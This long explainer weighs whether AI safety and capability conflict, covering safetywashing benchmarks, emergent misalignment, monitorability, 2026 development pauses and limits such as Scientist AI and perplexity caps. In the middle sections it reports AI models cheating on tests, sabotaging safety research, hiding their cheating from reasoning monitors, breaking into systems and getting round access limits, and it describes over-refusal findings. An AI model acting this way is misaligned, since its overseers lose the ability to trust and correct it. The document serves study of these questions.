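Some losses of capability are deliberate. If developers remove a model's knowledge of how to make nerve gas, it will do worse on a chemistry exam that covers the subject. This is a problem for a system meant to match experts in every field, since some experts have that knowledge.

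### Safetywashing

The alignment tax compares one model before and after training. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) instead compares many then-current models to see whether the more capable ones are also safer.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so a single number captured most of what made some models better than others.

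Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their results on safety tests, scored so that higher always meant safer. This correlation is 100% if two tests rank the models in the same order, −100% if the orders are opposite, and near zero if the rankings are unrelated. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

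| What the safety test measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 78.7%, 62.1% |
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Hard questions for research on supervising AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 77.7%, 88.8% |
| Avoiding social bias (CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval, BBQ Ambiguous) | 28.5%, 33.2%, −37.3% |
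| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals (three methods) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests mostly measured general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and say researchers can do the same in grant applications.

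As models became more capable, they got better at recognising good behaviour but didn't reliably behave better. A more capable model was more likely to identify flattery as a vice and also more likely to flatter. The weapons result is less surprising, because the test counts knowledge as a danger, and models with more general knowledge also have more knowledge about viruses.

Small details of a test can determine which group it belongs to. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure, adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the calibration error when a model is right with probability *p*. This term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the second scores worse only because it is less accurate. Ren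 and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and the calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, seems to disagree when he calls safety and alignment "AI capabilities" in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, but he doesn't expect them to take care of themselves either, because markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves. Dropping every problem that gets better with scale would also be risky, because some might not get better fast enough. For example, a model that makes up half as many medical facts as its predecessor may still make up too many for a hospital to use it.

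### Measurements since 2024

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable results. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that scores on some safety tests track capability. For example, one popular bias test describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and asks which is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "the man" might be prejudiced or just bad at reasoning. Accuracy on this test ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

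The more capable models tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings were similar for models from before and after October 2024, so they don't seem specific to one generation.

Safety tests also give conflicting results. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about what dose of a painkiller is lethal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same trade-off among 134 models and finds that eight safety benchmarks measure three separate abilities. A model can therefore become safer in one sense but less safe in another, or less useful.

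Agents are harder to score for safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used up to 22 models to examine four benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels which are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Another benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well by trying to do harm and failing.

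Models with more general knowledge were better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak secrets, Wang and colleagues found a correlation between knowledge and good behavior of −0.16 across 40 models, which is too weak and uncertain to count as a trend. The more knowledgeable models had seemed to behave worse in a smaller sample of 21 (−0.44). Among models with similar knowledge, safety also varied by developer. This suggests developers' choices matter, though the samples were small and other differences between the companies could explain the variation.

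### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change behaviour that the developers weren't trying to change. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were clearly misaligned. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

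Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to unrelated ones. Insecure code alone didn't cause it. When the users in the examples explained that they needed the code for a computer security class, the trained model answered unrelated questions normally, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

These researchers had used bad examples on purpose. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from more ordinary training, in which a model earned rewards for writing programs that passed automatic tests. The model had read documents describing ways to cheat on such tests, and it learned to use them. It then also began to sabotage AI safety research in some trials. A company that only wanted its model to program better could therefore have made it less safe by accident.

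The remedies took surprisingly little effort. When Anthropic told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour didn't appear. OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to repair a model with emergent misalignment. Good behaviour may generalise too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding artificial documents to the text from which a model first learns improved alignment, with only a marginal effect on general capability.

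Capability and safety affect each other during training, but improving one doesn't always reduce the other. The researchers in these experiments, however, knew what had gone wrong. In a large training run with thousands of kinds of tasks, developers might not notice that one of them rewards cheating.

### Declining monitorability

Monitorability is how well people can tell what a system is doing and why from its reasoning and behaviour. Reasoning models made this easier for a while because they write out much of their thinking in ordinary language. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, a person or a second model can read that and stop the model.

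In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. This is some of the better evidence for a real conflict between safety and capability. A more capable model may need to write down less of its reasoning, just as an adult who is good at arithmetic can multiply 17 by 24 and write only the answer, while a child has to write down steps that a teacher can check. The tasks the model can do without writing anything may come to include harmful ones.

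We can't tell from one model whether this is unavoidable, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways besides capability. Some of the loss could come from a training choice that the company could reverse. Safety training can also cause some of it. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers read a model's reasoning, found that it was cheating on programming tasks, and trained it not to have such thoughts. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

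Monitorability has since become a factor in what companies decide to build. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the effects of important new algorithms on safety and monitorability before using them in training. If the company ever rejects an effective algorithm because it would make a model's reasoning unreadable, it will have chosen safety in a real conflict with capability.

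### Automated alignment research

Capability could also help safety if AI systems did the safety research, as in Google DeepMind's bootstrapping plan. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems working as automated researchers had mitigated alignment failures. This is evidence that safety and capability don't simply conflict, since a weaker system couldn't have done the work.

The same skills also speed up work on capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI tools, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* Suppose it would take 12 months to build a dangerous system and 24 months to work out how to control it. If AI doubles the speed of both projects, they will take 6 and 12 months. The period of danger shrinks from 12 months to 6,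 but the dangerous system still arrives first. For the controls to be ready first, AI would have to speed up safety research much more than work on capability.

Barak doubts that anyone can build an automated scientist first, let it solve alignment, and only then release a safe AGI. He expects no clear gap between the arrival of AI systems that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful agents. He also expects safety to depend less on one brilliant idea than on many layers of protection, which take time to install. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak therefore wants developers to always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety.

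Outsiders could check a fixed share, which gives it an advantage over a promise to do safety research later. But a company could still count work on making its chatbot more helpful as "safety", the problem Ren and colleagues describe.

### The race argument

Many safety researchers work at companies that are trying to build AGI. They argue that they need the most advanced models because some failures appear only in them. Ren and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Sycophancy was worse in the more capable models, so a researcher who had studied only the weakest ones would have underestimated it.

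The opposing argument is that safety work at these companies speeds up the race to build AGI. The standard example is RLHF, which researchers concerned with safety helped develop as a way of teaching machines what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year it used RLHF to build ChatGPT. The technique made chatbots better behaved and turned them into a product, and ChatGPT's success drew huge investment into the field.

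Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a version of the first argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. For example, when somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

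Amodei admits a tension, since a leading company has more influence but being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) uses that admission against Amodei. He agrees that other companies follow Anthropic's example, but says they follow it in racing towards superintelligence as well as in safety. He thinks even the industry's best practices are woefully inadequate, so spreading them isn't worth speeding up the field, especially if Anthropic could spread them from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and questions whether the industry should regulate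 itself.

Much depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If rivals would have built equally capable models just as soon, its presence does little harm and its example is useful. If its success made them hurry, the harm could be great, and we can't know how the past six years would have gone without it. But even if safety research needs frontier models, it doesn't follow that safety-minded people should build them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow down and proposed, among other measures, giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. If that works, researchers could study the most advanced models without helping to build the next ones.

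### The AI-45° law

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, December 2024), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, proposes that AI safety and capability should improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, development should stay close to a 45-degree line. Yang, Lu and colleagues think actual development has fallen far below that line, resulting in "crippled AI", which is powerful but fragile.

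Despite the name, it is a recommendation, not a law of nature. Yang and colleagues allow some departure from the line but set two limits below it. Systems beyond the "red line" could cause irreversible catastrophe, for example by copying or improving themselves, seeking power, deceiving people, or helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The "yellow line" comes earlier and serves as a warning. A system that crosses it would need much stricter testing and protection.

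The yellow line is the more practical part, because a developer can test for a particular dangerous ability. The 45-degree line has a serious problem because neither axis has agreed units. If a company doubles the length of task its model can complete and halves the rate of harmful answers, nobody can tell whether it has stayed on the line, since stretching either axis would change the angle. And if safety tests measure several abilities, and improving some can worsen others, there is no single safety score to plot.

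Even if safety improves as fast as capability, that might not be enough. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day and makes one harmful mistake, which costs $1,000. Its successor does ten times as many tasks, including more important ones, so each mistake costs $10,000. If its error rate is ten times lower, it will still make one mistake a day, and the daily damage will be $10,000. The error rate would have to be 100 times lower to keep the average daily damage at $1,000.

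A better version of the rule would drop the angle and require developers to delay each increase in capability until safeguards are good enough for it. In September 2026 Amodei similarly said that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on risk "has time to keep up".

### Pauses and changed commitments in 2026

AI companies have previously promised to wait. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels, and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released its first level 3 model, Claude Opus 4, without fully defining level 4. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024, and that the current version listed which capabilities would require level 4. That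 version lacked the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had originally promised.

The February 2026 revision was more important. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This supports the race argument better than any technical result does, because the new condition concerned rivals rather than whether a model could be both safe and capable.

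Both companies then paused some work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It did so "despite the competitive cost", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

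These decisions show that companies can pause despite competition. But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company will wait before something goes wrong. Anthropic provided better evidence in late November, when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

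Six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would have used up about half of it. But the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record, so it could afford the delay better than most. Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He wants laws that would slow every company down, and OpenAI has since proposed common limits on capability that would rise as safeguards improved.

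### Conflict or competition?

Anthropic's transfer of staff suggests that safety and capability compete for resources. The people now working on security and alignment were presumably building a better model before. If the extra weeks and people let the company meet its new standards and the model is still as capable as planned, then safety had lacked time and staff. If Anthropic meets the standards only by leaving out methods that would have made the model more capable, then safety and capability conflict at a technical level.

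The same comparison works for the alignment tax. Researchers could give a team all the time and computing power it wanted and see whether the tax disappeared. The rewritten training examples suggest that much of it would disappear, at least for refusals and reasoning. If the tax survived every method and grew as models improved, that would be strong evidence that safety and capability conflict. For monitorability, the most useful experiment would compare two equally capable models, one of them trained to keep its reasoning readable. If nobody could make the readable model as capable as the other, people would have to choose between understanding a system and having the most capable one.

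Competition can also make a small conflict between safety and capability matter much more. A company with no rivals could easily accept a model that was 2% less capable and much safer, but a company whose rivals are weeks behind might not. *Alignment Pretraining* makes the related point that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that require little sacrifice. A law that applied to every company would remove much of this competitive pressure without changing the technology.

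GPT-6.1 Astra may provide a clearer answer than any of these experiments. If OpenAI eventually releases a version that is just as good at long, difficult tasks and stays within its authority, then the shelved model needed only more work. But if every version that stays within its authority stops too early to finish those tasks, then at least some of what made the model capable also made it unsafe.

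## Would limits on generality, agency or intelligence make a system safe?

If some of what makes a system capable also makes it unsafe, developers could leave that part out. Researchers have proposed AI that is less general, AI that never acts on its own, and AI whose intelligence is capped at an agreed level. Each proposal gives up something people wanted from AGI, and sometimes the result is no longer AGI.

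### A collection of narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as one agent with its own goals. He expected companies to keep building software for particular jobs as AI improved. One service would translate documents, another would design circuits, and a third would look for flaws in the designs. He called the collection "comprehensive AI services".

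Each service does a bounded task with limited time and computing power, then stops. A translation service needs deep knowledge of two languages, but having more money or continuing to run after the task is done wouldn't help it translate. Even AI research could work this way, with some services suggesting new learning methods and others testing them. AI could then keep improving AI without any single system rewriting itself.

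This would give testers a stated use for every product, but users would lose the convenience of one assistant that can both translate a lease and diagnose a sick cow.

The main objection is that narrow parts can add up to a general system. Suppose a company has one service that turns a goal into a list of tasks, another that picks the right service for each task, and another that checks whether the results have brought the goal closer. An engineer could connect them with a short program that repeats these steps until the goal is met. Every part would be narrow, but the whole would pursue any goal somebody typed in, and tests of the separate parts might not reveal what it would do. Drexler knew that the collection would be general, and his subtitle is *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. He argued that people could have general capability without building a general agent, but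 someone could still build one.

AI also developed differently from how Drexler expected. Developers found that one large model, trained only to predict text, could translate, write programs and answer medical questions, because text contains examples of nearly every kind of mental work. A company that wants a narrow service now often starts with a general model and restricts it. In 2023 Drexler described an "open agency model" that suits such systems better. Under this approach, some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan, and other systems carry out its steps within limits on time and scope. All the models can be general, because the limits apply to each model's role.

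Narrowness wouldn't prevent every disaster either, since the software in the Therac-25 was as narrow as software gets.

### The "pick two" trilemma

Some writers on AI safety conjecture that an AI system can excel at any two of generality, agency and alignment only by compromising on the third. Agency here means the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps by acting in the world.

| What developers keep | What they limit | Example |
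|---|---|---|
| Generality and alignment | Agency | An "oracle" that only answers questions |
| Agency and alignment | Generality | A self-driving car, which can't manipulate the stock market |
| Generality and agency | Alignment | An autonomous AGI that nobody can fully trust |

The conjecture is about what people know how to build, so a single trustworthy general agent would refute it. Humans are general and agentic, and most behave tolerably well, which suggests that such an agent is at least possible. However, a person who behaves badly can usually do only limited damage, because other people are about as capable and can stop him.

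Chatbots were once the standard example of a general system with little agency. Companies have since given similar models web browsers and email accounts and let them work alone for hours. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authority, which fits the conjecture, but one model's failure doesn't show that every model must fail. The three properties also come in degrees, and the trilemma sets no threshold for any of them. A fairly general agent that is allowed to spend $50 and work for an hour might be aligned enough for its job.

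### Scientist AI

The most detailed plan for building AI without agency comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. Later that year he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that might explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. Today's models learn first to imitate what people write and then to please them, whereas Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence to explain. If a man writes that a herbal tea cured his cold, the tea might have worked, he might have recovered anyway, or he might have written it to sell tea.

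The system would also keep several theories in mind at once. Suppose scientists ask whether a new bacterium would cause serious harm if they released it in a field. One theory, which has a 90% chance of being right, puts the risk at 0.1%. The other has a 10% chance of being right and puts the risk at 20%. The answer averages the two:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.021

or about 2%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report a risk about 20 times lower.

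People would lose a great deal by giving up agency in AI systems. Scientist AI could suggest an experiment, but someone else would have to run it. Whether the system would be an AGI depends on the definition. It could do well on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it would not meet the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

Critics expect users to turn such a tool into an agent. A businessman could ask which action would most increase his profits, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A few lines of code could do this for him continuously. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools, partly because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step.

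Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high. With a limit of 1%, it would block the release of the bacterium. The businessman could use his agent, as long as the guardrail stayed in place.

The limit would have to be much stricter for an agent that acts often. If an agent took 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.9% chance of disaster, every action would pass a 1% limit, but a disaster would be almost certain. To keep the total risk over a million actions below 1%, the limit for each would have to be about one in 100 million, and nobody knows how to check the accuracy of such a small estimate. The guardrail also protects people only from agents that have one. Somebody who stole a copy of Scientist AI could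 build an agent without it, so the plan also depends on security and law.

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect what it predicts. If a trusted system publicly predicts that a bank will fail, customers will withdraw their money and the bank may fail as a result. Training that rewarded accurate forecasts could therefore favour self-fulfilling ones. Designers can reduce this danger by having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

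### Bounded alignment

If *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) is right, no useful AGI could be as passive as Scientist AI. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, takes animals and humans as his model and defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf" in almost any situation, including very unfamiliar ones. He thinks such an agent needs drives, including curiosity, the motivation to learn and a sense of self-preservation, to succeed in a complex and hazardous world.

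Minai compares the obedience, honesty and transparency that owners want from a machine with 13 other qualities it needs to do difficult work, including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning. He argues that even a robot waiter or nursing home attendant would need all 13, because otherwise it would constantly ask for instructions and make bad choices when something unexpected happened. A machine creative enough to solve problems in its own way could also deceive and disobey. One that kept learning might gradually lose the good behaviour it had when it left the factory. He concludes that the goal of perfectly safe AGI "misunderstands the nature of general intelligence".

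Part of this conclusion follows from Minai's definition. If general intelligence means pursuing one's own interests, then Scientist AI doesn't have it, even if it helps cure many diseases. Language models also fit the theory poorly. Minai describes them as passive and lacking drives, yet GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

His argument that a machine must set its own sub-goals is more convincing. Nobody can write down in advance everything a nursing home attendant should do if a resident faints while the lift is broken. But a machine can choose sub-goals without wanting to survive for its own sake. A car's navigation system, for example, finds a new route after a wrong turn but has no drive for self-preservation.

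Minai recommends "bounded alignment" instead of perfection. The agent's behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everybody it affects, and he thinks people should expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. This resembles engineers' idea of tolerable risk, but it considers only how often the agent misbehaves, not how much harm it does. An error rate that is tolerable in a person could also be intolerable in a system that makes a billion decisions a day. Minai expects AGI to out-think people and to learn over a far longer lifespan, which is a good reason to hold it to a stricter standard than people or trained animals.

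### Artificial stupidity

Developers could also keep a system general but limit its intelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) is an early proposal of this kind. An AI is "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. Video game designers already do this. A computer-controlled enemy could have perfect aim, but they make it miss its first shot so the player can tell where the attack is coming from.

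Trazzi and Yampolskiy would limit an AGI's memory, processing speed and other resources, and perhaps give it some human biases. They estimate that the brain stores at most 10¹⁵ bits and cite an estimate that it performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. But they would allow an AGI much less storage than a brain, because they think that with more than 10 gigabytes it could keep its own copy of Wikipedia and have instant access to an unsafe amount of human knowledge.

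That storage limit no longer looks sensible, because storage is a poor guide to intelligence. The small model Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion parameters, which take up about 8 gigabytes at one byte each, so it is within the limit. It has information about far more subjects than any person does, yet it is nowhere near an AGI.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that restricting hardware isn't enough. A slow machine might still reason better than any human, and a machine with internet access might buy more computing power. They also note that precisely specifying the limits of human thought would be as hard as passing an unrestricted Turing test, in which a machine must answer any question as a person would. Rough limits on speed or memory would be much easier to set.

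It matters whether a system lacks an ability or only hides it. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine posing as a human could get sums wrong on purpose, even though it was able to do them. If developers trained an AGI to hide its skills in this way, they would be teaching it to conceal things from people, which is the behavior testers are trying to catch.

An AGI limited to human-level intelligence would still be an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so this proposal could in principle make "safe AGI" a coherent goal. Such a system might be very useful, though probably not powerful enough for Soares's pivotal act. But limiting each machine's intelligence doesn't limit the number of copies, and a million human-level machines would still be dangerous.

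### Why OpenAI wants a limit on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a much higher limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had instead suggested, in 2023, an agreed limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year.

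Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Suppose a finance minister gets a 10,000-page economic plan from an aligned superintelligence. No human can follow the reasoning, but every earlier plan has worked. She can reject the plan but has no grounds to. After a few years, the machine is effectively running the economy, and she couldn't tell if its aims began to drift.

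An aligned system might help her to understand the plan, but a summary she could follow would leave out most of the reasoning, and she would have to trust that it left out nothing important.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz doubts that any AI company has a good plan for keeping people in charge. "Handoverism" means planning to let AI systems take over. The only alternative to a handover he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak hopes people can keep control with the help of AI monitors and aligned systems that stay ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

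Altman and Brockman's second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. They leave society to decide how much more intelligent than people the machines should eventually become. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

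### Perplexity

Limiting a system's intelligence requires a way to measure it. OpenAI favours using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

A model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers record the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. The *loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and

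perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the first correct token a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Predicting text can require reasoning, since a model that could reliably predict the next line of a mathematical proof would have to follow the proof. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. He has also warned that AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress could then outrun work on monitoring and safety (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’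 as key safety metric*).

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, this loss equals a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as developing a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

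Mint's *What is perplexity metric* also quotes him admitting that the measure has weaknesses. One is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable for any reader. As models approach this minimum, the loss will fall by smaller amounts, but each drop may correspond to a larger leap in intelligence. A limit that was only slightly too loose could then let through a much more capable model.

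### Responses to the perplexity limit

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, comes afterwards and can greatly improve the model without changing its pretraining loss. The scores below combine many tests of capability and come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

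| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed nearly all the progress made in that time. He still thinks perplexity is well worth tracking as one measure among several.

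Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,200 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model would look close to Pachocki's danger zone only because its tokens are shorter. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead easily fixes this, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that they could adjust for it.

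Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If a model has a loss of 0.68 and 1% of the test's tokens contain a Z, its developers could make it give each of those tokens a probability 22,000 times too low. The loss on each of those tokens, −ln *p*, would rise by 10, which would raise the average loss by 0.1 to 0.78. The model would then pass a rule against losses below 0.7 with almost all its abilities intact. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary perplexity limit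 would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing AI down.

People also disagree about whether limiting pretraining would make models safer. IT之家 reports Kaplan's concern that developers would then rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that the more heavily pretrained models may only have been better at recognising tests. On the other side, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning. If monitoring is the weakest safeguard, this is a good reason to limit how far developers lower perplexity in particular.

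Perplexity also can't measure how intelligent a machine is "relative to people". In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody would call superintelligent. Researchers would have to work out separately which human skills go with which level of loss, and they have no record of predicting this in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's graph.

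Kaplan would rather combine several measures. He suggests tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, placing outside auditors inside companies, and testing finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any limit on the models that companies may train. He argues that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in place, so a country that stole those methods could leap ahead. He prefers a cap on computing power, and he doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

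### Which proposals still aim at safe AGI?

| Proposal | What it limits | Is the result an AGI? | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services (Drexler) | The range of each system | No single service is, though the whole collection might be | Replaced by many safe narrow systems |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Action and goals | Yes if AGI means mental ability, no if it requires autonomy | Rescued under the first definition, replaced under the second |
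| Bounded alignment (Minai) | What people expect from the system | Yes | Kept, with a lower standard of safety |
| Artificial stupidity (Trazzi and Yampolskiy) | Memory, speed and skill | Yes, at about human level | Rescued, if the limits hold and few copies exist |
| Limits on superintelligence (OpenAI) | How far AI exceeds people | Yes | Kept, with human control as a further aim |

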